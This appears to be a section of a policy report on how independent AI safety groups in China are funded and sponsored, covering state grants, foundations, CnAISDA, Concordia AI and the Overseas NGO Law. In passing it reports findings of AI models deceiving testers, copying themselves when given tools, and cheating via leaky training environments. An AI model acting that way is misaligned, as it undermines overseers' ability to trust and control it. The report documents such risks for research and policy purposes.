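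The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, included the alignment of large models in a call for proposals on generative AI in December 2023. Only universities, research institutes and other public-benefit bodies that do basic research can register as hosts for the foundation's grants, and the host receives the money and oversees the spending.

The six-person team in Beijing that tests AI models cannot be a host because it is registered as a company. In some programmes, a team member could apply through a university that agreed to take on the project, but the university would then hold the grant. If the team had registered as a social service institution, it might qualify as a host.

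Cities give money to companies more freely, though for AI in general rather than for safety work specifically. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, reports that Shenzhen distributed nearly 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in "training power vouchers" to about 40 firms in March 2025. Hangzhou allocates 250 million yuan a year to its programme. Yizhuang, an economic development zone in Beijing, has 100 million yuan a year and refunds 30% of a firm's computing costs, up to 20 million yuan.

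If the Beijing team were eligible in Yizhuang and spent 500,000 yuan on computing, it would get 150,000 back. It would still have to cover the other 350,000 and six salaries. Officials may also be reluctant to subsidise a company that looks for faults in other firms' models, because cities run these schemes to help firms build and use AI.

Government departments can buy research and testing too. Under Ministry of Finance rules in force since 2020, companies may compete for such contracts alongside registered non-profits. A contract to test models for a ministry would give a team income without requiring it to have a supervisory unit, but the ministry could insist on keeping the results confidential.

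Some senior Chinese scientists want far more money for safety. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, both work at Tsinghua University. In 2024 they co-wrote an article in *Science* that urged large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. There is no public sign that a Chinese funder has adopted that target.

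### Companies and private donors

AI developers have begun to spend more visibly on safety. In October 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was setting up a Model-Alignment & Preparedness department in its Seed AI lab. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) attributes the news to an internal email that the Chinese news site The Paper obtained. The same month, Concordia's newsletter covered DeepSeek's efforts to stop AI agents from cheating on their tasks.

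Most companies' safety teams are probably still small. CMLKevin and Sun, who spoke with employees, report that project leads want senior researchers to work on making models more capable, and that many people in the companies think slowing development would cost too much.

The Beijing team could charge developers for finding faults that their own staff have no time to look for. However, according to EconoTimes, Nick Corvino points out in a ChinaTalk essay that commercial safety providers need customers who are willing to pay. A developer hurrying to release a model may not want to pay for a test that could delay the release.

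Private donors could also fund this work, though large-scale philanthropy is fairly new in China. Corvino dates the growth of the modern charitable sector to the years after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. Some of the best-known private science funding goes to individual scientists. The XPLORER Prize, which Tencent supports, gives each winner 3 million yuan over five years. A university researcher who works on AI safety could win one, but the prize rewards scientific promise, and a panel of senior scientists would probably find a new method of interpreting models easier to judge than a training course or a policy newsletter.

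A business that does not develop AI, such as a battery manufacturer, would be a better donor for an independent tester because it has no model to protect. Someone would still have to persuade its managers that AI safety deserves the money more than a school or a hospital.

### Joining a larger institution

A group that cannot raise enough money or register as it would like can work through a domestic sponsor. The four common arrangements give the sponsor very different amounts of control. The table shows what is usual for each, though a contract can change it.

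| Arrangement | Who holds the bank account | Who signs | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre inside a university | The university | The university, or a department with its authority | The university's leaders |
| Project under a foundation | The foundation | The foundation | The foundation's council, or the officials who oversee the foundation |
| Joint report | Each partner keeps its own | Each partner, for itself | Either partner can withdraw its name and its own material |
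| Hosted forum | Whichever organiser is paying | That organiser, with the venue or the main conference | The main conference or the venue, as well as the organisers |

A university centre offers the most support. The Global AI Innovation Governance Center at Fudan University in Shanghai, for example, has its office in the university's think-tank building. Its July 2026 report on trends in AI governance lists 13 people. The three most senior also hold research posts at the Fudan Development Institute, the university's think tank, and the other ten are project managers and research assistants. A small group that became such a centre would gain students and a legal home, and a foreign university could work with it under the academic exemption in the Overseas NGO Law. But the university would control its budget and appointments, so the group would no longer count as independent.

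A group can keep more of its identity under a foundation. Chinese foundations often set up "special funds" for particular causes, with their own names and advisory committees. A special fund is not a legal person, so the foundation receives the donations, signs the contracts and is responsible for the spending. If the Beijing team found a donor willing to give 1 million yuan, the foundation could accept the gift and pay the team's company to run the tests. The team could keep its staff and choose its methods, but it would lose its income if the foundation's council decided AI had become too sensitive.

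Groups keep control of their own money when they collaborate on reports and forums. For instance, *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), describes a forum in Shanghai that drew more than 300 people. I-AIIG organised it with the International AI Governance Association and a project hub of the United Nations University. A small group that helps to organise such an event meets officials and foreign researchers, but it may have to accept a partner's choice of speakers.

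### Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab

Concordia AI has used both of these lighter arrangements. In July 2025 it and Shanghai AI Lab published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies that develop the most advanced models. It has six stages, in which a developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses how each risk could arise, compares the results with the thresholds, reduces the risks and assigns responsibility for managing them. The framework covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and wider harm to society.

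There are two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should strengthen the safeguards and limit who can use the model. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend development or deployment.

The laboratory also published the results of testing models against these thresholds for seven kinds of risk. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people, and the laboratory could not rule out the same for biological and chemical risks. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were in the yellow zone for deception or copying themselves.

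Shanghai AI Lab has computing power and official standing that a small group like Concordia lacks, and the lab could use Concordia's knowledge of foreign developers' safety policies. It is unconfirmed whether either paid the other. Concordia remained free to find other partners, such as Z.AI in 2026.

The partnership probably also improved Concordia's access to officials, since the laboratory's director later became chair of the national AI safety standards group. But Concordia may have earned its place on standards committees through its other work.

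Concordia holds its forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main annual AI event. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks and Concordia hosted an AI Safety and Governance Forum, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). President Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time in 2026. Speakers at Concordia's forum that year included Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan, the American scholar Alondra Nelson, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. They discussed open-weight models and the prospect of self-improving AI systems.

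Concordia also launched the new version of its risk-monitoring platform at the 2026 conference. Few places would give such a launch more political protection, since the government uses the conference to promote Chinese AI. But Concordia needs the main organisers' goodwill every summer. It is unconfirmed who paid for Concordia's forums.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries set up from 2023. It debuted in Paris on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of an international AI summit. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and I-AIIG organised the side event, according to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The association's website described its role as "representing China" in dialogue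 with similar institutes abroad, according to DigiChina's analysis *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, published at Stanford University.

The association's legal form is unclear. Its English name suggests a membership association, which would normally register with the civil affairs authorities, but its Chinese name means "research network". A network does not need to be a legal person if its members sign contracts and spend money in their own names. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews, is the most detailed account. It found that the association's telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, but it does not state whether the association had registered. The Ministry of Civil Affairs' public register of non-profits would be the place to check.

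The members are of three types, according to Singer and colleagues:

- universities, above all Tsinghua;
- government-backed research centres, including the Beijing Academy of AI and Shanghai AI Lab;
- research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, namely the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

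The last of these surprised Singer and colleagues because it had done little international work on AI. They suggest it may provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or represent developers' interests. An independent group such as Concordia fits none of the three types.

In June 2025 CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, so an outside group had no new fund to apply to. If the association wanted to commission a study, one of its members would presumably have to sign the contract and pay. The British institute started with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff, though the comparison is a little unfair because several of CnAISDA's members already had people testing models and the association did not need to duplicate them.

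Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security centre at Tsinghua, wrote that the association had government support but did not name the department. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body. According to AI Frontiers, an official from the commission has spoken publicly about the association.

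During 2024, several institutions in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become the national institute, and some put up websites implying they already were. Making the institute a coalition let the government support all the main candidates without choosing one. It also gave outsiders little chance to join, since the places went to institutions that already had official standing.

By 2026 CnAISDA was doing more than attending summits. On 18 July it held a closed-door workshop at the World AI Conference, with more than 70 participants from China and abroad. I-AIIG reports that the association plans to keep researching how to test advanced models and to promote safety standards. Its members may do most of that work.

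### The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was one of the people behind the earlier proposals. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later became director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Singer and colleagues describe the institute as a municipal version of a national safety institute and say it appears to test Chinese models. According to a profile on a Beijing Normal University website, the institute serves the capital and shares its work with other provinces and cities.

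The institute's budget and legal form are unconfirmed. It may be the closest China has to a public AI safety body whose leader chose the subject long before it was popular. Its leader, Zeng, has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. But because the institute serves the city in an official role, this report does not count it as independent.

### Do sponsors limit what groups can say?

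Insiders have better access. Xue can raise an idea with the State Council, and CAICT works with an industry alliance that persuaded 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, to sign safety commitments. A small group could publish an excellent proposal for such commitments and get no reply from any of those companies.

Protection is harder to document, because there is no record of the inspections that officials chose not to carry out. Officials would plausibly hesitate longer before closing a centre at Tsinghua than a company with six employees, but this is untested for AI safety, as there is no confirmed example of the authorities penalising either kind of group for its safety work.

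There is some evidence that official sponsors narrow the choice of topics. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's members test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping users make chemical weapons, but also for output that the government thinks would harm China's image. The second kind of testing takes researchers' time away from the first. University presidents are generally Party officials, and Singer and colleagues conclude that university research priorities stay in line with national goals. CnAISDA was not set up to test Chinese companies' models, which spares the government a dispute over whether to prioritize safety or growth.

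Concordia AI reported that a major state-affiliated think tank also gave low-to-medium priority to the risk of humans losing control of highly capable AI, because it thought this unlikely in the near term. Many independent experts hold the same view, so the ranking doesn't prove political pressure. Official priorities can also change, and in September 2026 Concordia's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to AI's use in biology. Research on either subject is now easier to present to a state sponsor than it was two years ago.

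The evidence that sponsors suppress unwelcome technical findings is weak. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan, a state university, reported that when given suitable tools, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba copied itself in 90% of trials and one from the American company Meta did so in 50%. The researchers called self-replication a red line that AI systems had now crossed. This finding was unflattering to Alibaba, and the state-affiliated think tank's tests of coding models were also unflattering to the industry.

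Senior figures can also be blunt in public. At the World AI Conference in 2024, Yao said that if people did nothing about advanced AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Yao has a Turing Award and a letter of praise from Xi, so a recent graduate might not be shown the same tolerance.

All of these criticize models or warn about technology, and none blames a ministry for a bad decision. A group with a state sponsor can probably publish a poor test score for a Chinese model, but would have much more trouble publishing a report that called a new safety regulation useless. An unsponsored group might not publish that report either, because the secrecy and NGO laws also discourage it, so it is hard to say how much of the lack of such criticism is due to sponsors.

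Company money creates a different problem, because the company may restrict what auditors publish. CMLKevin and Sun may soon face this. They have publicly pointed out that two-thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released with one of its models had leaks in their records of past changes, which a model could exploit to cheat. They could cite this freely because Xiaomi had published the environments. They also plan to publish regular reports on the faults their auditors find inside Chinese developers. A developer that lets auditors see unreleased training tasks will almost certainly ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement, and may want to approve each report.

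The auditors could ask for the right to publish general findings without naming the company, after giving it time to fix the problems. Having several customers would also help, because losing one would not close the group. Neither protection is worth much unless the auditors arrange it before the first payment, while they can still afford to refuse the work.

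## Do these laws explain why there are so few independent groups?

The laws only partly explain why there are so few independent groups. They help explain why independent AI safety groups get so little money from abroad and why no known group campaigns in public. They are less helpful in explaining why so few people have set up a company to do this work, even though registering one takes days, or why no Chinese foundation is known to fund it. The growth of safety research inside universities, state laboratories and companies probably matters at least as much as the laws.

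### Four explanations

More than one of these explanations can be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The law blocks registration and foreign money | Growth in universities and companies, which already have legal status, but not among new non-profits | Large, lawful foreign grants in a similar field |
| Foreign funders stay away out of caution | Little foreign money even for work the law allows | Funders who tried to give and met a refusal |
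| Few people wanted to found such groups | Few groups of any legal form, in the mainland or offshore | Many founders who tried and failed |
| State institutes and universities took up the subject and the talent | Fast growth inside institutions, with likely founders taking jobs there | Independent groups growing just as fast |

The first two are hard to separate, because the law may have made the funders cautious. If a foundation reads Article 32 and gives its money elsewhere, there is no refused application to show that the law deterred it. The difference still matters in practice, because funders can decide to use the lawful routes that already exist, while only Beijing can change the law.

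### Chinese non-profits since 2017

A good test would compare the same groups' income for several years before and after the Overseas NGO Law took effect. Most of the available research relies on interviews instead, which show how the law hurt particular groups but are less useful for measuring how much money they lost. One of the few figures is a forecast by a worker at an environmental NGO in Guangzhou, cited by the German Marshall Fund. The worker expected the NGO's funding to fall by 10% in 2017 because some foreign donors could no longer give.

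For *Ten Years After the Charity Law*, Wu (2026) interviewed 37 people from 30 grassroots NGOs in the Pearl River Delta, in southern China, between September 2021 and May 2022. In 2020, a local government there unexpectedly rejected an overseas NGO's funding proposal for a project that had run for years, which left several Chinese groups in financial distress. Staff at a rights group expected the authorities not to approve its foreign funders, so the group closed when its money ran out.

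Some of the law's effects began before it was passed. Holbig and Lang's *China's Overseas NGO Law and the Future of International Civil Society*, based on 28 interviews and on fieldwork between 2016 and 2020, describes Nanfeiyan, a group for migrant workers in Guangdong that received both city grants and money from foreign sponsors such as Oxfam. Soon after state media announced the draft law in late 2014, the police began to watch the group's foreign ties more closely and its local government partners withdrew. By the end of 2015 the group had gone underground and the police had arrested its founder on embezzlement charges. A study that covered only the period from January 2017, when the law took effect, would miss this case.

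Holbig and Lang call the Nanfeiyan case rather dramatic, and found no immediate exodus of foreign NGOs. They think the law is more likely to push out some foreign organisations and let Chinese ones take over their work than to end all foreign-backed activity.

Foreign money was also shrinking for reasons unrelated to the law. Yin (2025), in *High-level landscape analysis of civil society support ecosystems*, studied 18 Chinese organisations, most of them relatively independent. Some international foundations, reportedly including Ford, had left or planned to give less. Yin attributes this partly to the law and partly to a belief that China is now too rich to need development aid.

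Chinese donors have not filled the gap. Donations fell by 8.7% in 2024 to 126 billion yuan (about $18 billion), the fourth straight annual decline, according to Caixin Global's *China's Charitable Giving Declines Amid Wobbly Economy and Fraud Scandals* (2026). A weak economy and distrust of charities would have made fundraising hard for a new AI safety group under any law.

The income of Chinese foundations fell by 15% in the same year because one very large gift had raised the 2023 total. Caixin Global's *China's Charities Contract for First Time as Donors Turn to Universities* (2026) reports that the gift, a non-cash donation from overseas to a health foundation, was worth 23.6 billion yuan. Without it, income would have risen by about 4%, although cash donations fell by 12%. Chinese foundations can evidently still receive very large foreign gifts, but if this donor was a company, the Overseas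 NGO Law did not apply to it.

### Climate work under the same law

Climate change is the most useful comparison, because foreign foundations have funded work on it in China under the same rules. In *Foundation funding for climate change mitigation*, Wagner, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that international foundations gave an average of $75 million a year to cut China's emissions between 2017 and 2020. Their grants rose by 20% in the law's second year and then stayed level. Nearly 350 organisations received money, and more than half of them got less than $50,000 a year.

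The law therefore does not prevent foreign foundations from supporting a field that the government favours, but it does seem to affect who gets the money. International NGOs working in China received 36%, Chinese government-affiliated research institutes 15%, Chinese NGOs 9% and Chinese universities 8%. Wagner and colleagues attribute international NGOs' large share partly to funders' own preferences and partly to the ban on direct grants from unregistered foundations. Some of those NGOs pass money on to Chinese groups, so Chinese NGOs probably receive more than 9%. The figures begin in 2017, so they don't cover how foundations divided their money before the law.

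If AI safety funders gave $5 million a year to work in China and divided it in the same way, Chinese NGOs would get $450,000, enough to pay for one and a half teams like the six-person group in Beijing. Even generous and entirely lawful foreign funding might support only a few independent groups.

Climate work also benefits from specialist organisations such as Energy Foundation China, which collect money from many foundations and make the individual grants, so foreign donors do not have to find a Chinese partner for each one. No such intermediary is known for AI safety. A general intermediary such as Give2Asia could do the paperwork, but it would need advice on which model-testing projects were good.

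### Steering money by denying legal status

The German Marshall Fund quotes Jessica Batke, an editor at ChinaFile, who argues that the government has quietly steered foreign money away from fields it likes less by refusing legal status to Chinese groups in those fields, which also cuts them off from foreign grants. If civil affairs officials don't register any labour rights groups, for example, a foreign donor without a mainland office may find no eligible partner to file its project, so the police never have to reject it.

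This fits Wu's finding that groups giving injured workers legal advice had largely disappeared from the Pearl River Delta. The remaining workers' groups spoke of serving "migrant populations" and offered hobby clubs and cheap early education. But direct pressure from officials could have produced the same change, so Wu's finding doesn't show how much of it came from the loss of foreign grants.

The argument applies less well to AI safety, which the leadership supports. There is no confirmed case of officials refusing to register an AI safety group. An AI safety group that registers as a company is still in much the same position as the labour groups, because it cannot file a foreign donor's project. But this results from its choice of legal form, and officials may never have considered the subject of its work.

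### How cautious are foreign funders?

Plantan interviewed foreign organisations that had stopped working in China without being refused registration. One heard from a colleague with government ties that officials had blacklisted it as a threat and would never let it register. It ended all its work in China without applying. A former employee of another organisation regretted that it had left quietly, because other groups then "wasted so much time and money trying to register".

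Wagner and colleagues report that China produced almost 30% of the world's greenhouse gases but received less than 6% of foundations' climate funding. Foundations may therefore be cautious about funding work in China even when the subject isn't sensitive. The law may have contributed to this gap, but so may distance, language and a preference for familiar organisations.

There is little evidence about AI safety funders in particular. 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a careers guide first published in 2018, mentions that Coefficient Giving had recently funded several organisations that worked in China. At least one major funder was therefore willing to support China-related work. Whether any of that money went to a mainland group or to AI safety is unconfirmed.

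### One founder's difficulties in 2023

In 2023 a pseudonymous writer in China said on an English-language forum that they knew of only one group in the country doing technical alignment work. Its founder was paying for everything personally and had been unable to navigate Western non-profit funding. The writer did not know why Chinese supporters of the cause had not helped, but guessed that they and the founder had each waited for the other to get in touch. Someone who identified themselves as the founder replied that a lack of money was slowing the research.

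This is one person's account, and it probably overlooked work at universities. Still, it supports the second explanation better than the first, because the obstacle it describes is the foreign funding process and it mentions no refusal by Chinese officials. It also offers some evidence on whether people wanted to do the work, since the writer's colleagues found AI risk interesting and said they would consider changing jobs if a company paid well for work on it.

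Non-profits rarely pay well. The writer thought $50,000 to $100,000 a year would be a high wage for someone with a doctorate in the field. Yin cites a 2023 survey of Chinese environmental groups in which average pay was 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and the typical group had three staff. An engineer with a family could easily care about AI safety and still decide not to found a group because of the low pay.

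People who want to work on safety now have many more potential employers than in 2023, but most are institutions. Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups in its 2026 survey, and ByteDance was setting up a safety department. Since 2023, CMLKevin and Sun have also built a community that runs courses, but they and other independent founders were still looking for money in 2026.

### Advice against outreach

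Some people who might have built public groups in China had advice not to. The 2018 guide from 80,000 Hours warned against broad outreach there for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. It gave three main reasons:

- Outreach is hard to reverse. Articles stay online and first impressions last, and a group that the Chinese government blacklists may never recover.
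- The message is easy to get wrong. An early translation of "effective altruism" implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk" closely resembled the name of a computer game.
- Mass publicity simplifies complicated ideas, in the West as well as in China.

The guide instead recommended building a few strong relationships with Chinese experts, and said the field needed knowledge of China more than money. That advice would tend to produce contacts with professors rather than new organisations.

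The warning made sense for a movement with few Chinese speakers. It was about promoting effective altruism to the public, so it was not a reason to avoid founding a small research group. Nobody has measured how many people followed it, but it is a possible reason for the lack of early groups, and it would have applied even if registration had been easy. However, the guide warned of blacklisting partly because of how the state treats independent groups.

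### Which work has grown since 2024

AI safety work in China expanded between 2024 and 2026. Over the same period, the law became stricter in some areas, such as secrecy and unregistered groups, and looser in others, such as small transfers of personal data. The ban on money from overseas NGOs that have neither registered nor filed did not change.

| Kind of work | Position in late 2026 | Likeliest reason |
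|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Growing, mostly at universities and state-backed laboratories | State money and existing legal status |
| Safety teams in AI companies | Growing from a small base | Developers' own needs |
| Standards and policy advice | Growing, mostly in state-linked bodies; Concordia AI takes part | Official demand |
| Training courses | At least one independent community | Low costs |
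| Public campaigning | No known mainland group | Political limits on all non-profits |
| Independent grant-making | No known mainland funder of AI safety | Few interested donors |

80,000 Hours now lists university laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai that work on alignment or on interpreting models, and a Shanghai AI Lab project on AI systems whose behaviour researchers can verify mathematically. A government framework from 2025 acknowledges the danger of losing control of AI. This growth shows that Chinese law does not prevent AI safety work in general. It is much weaker evidence about independent groups, because a professor who starts a safety project needs no new registration and can often work with foreign universities under the academic exemption. Both the first and the fourth explanations predict this kind of growth.

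If registration were the main obstacle, more founders would presumably have set up companies, which need no supervisory unit. Few such companies are visible, so the main obstacle is probably a lack of money, founders or both. AI Governance Exchange chose Singapore, where it could accept foreign grants freely, and still raised only about $12,000. One small appeal is not conclusive, but it shows that leaving the mainland does not by itself solve a group's money problem.

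### Campaigning and grant-making

Political control explains the absence of campaigning better than the rules on foreign money do. A group funded entirely by Chinese donors would still take a serious risk by organising a petition to halt the training of large models. Wu describes authorities pressing Chinese foundations to stop raising money with groups under police scrutiny. There may also be little public demand for such a campaign, but people who wanted one would have good reason to keep quiet.

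The lack of a Chinese grant-maker has less to do with the law. Starting a foundation takes 2 million yuan, a modest sum for a successful technology founder, and a donor could also work through an existing foundation. But private giving to new causes is still limited. In Wagner and colleagues' early figures, Chinese donations for climate work were only about $20 million a year in 2017 and 2018, even though the government had endorsed the cause. Much of that went to land use, which is easier to explain to donors than electricity-market reform, and easier still than the problem of AI models deceiving their testers.

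A new grant-maker would also have only two or three independent groups in the country to fund, so it would probably give most of its money to universities, at least at first. It could instead pay people to start new groups, but it would have to support them for several years before it knew whether they were any good.
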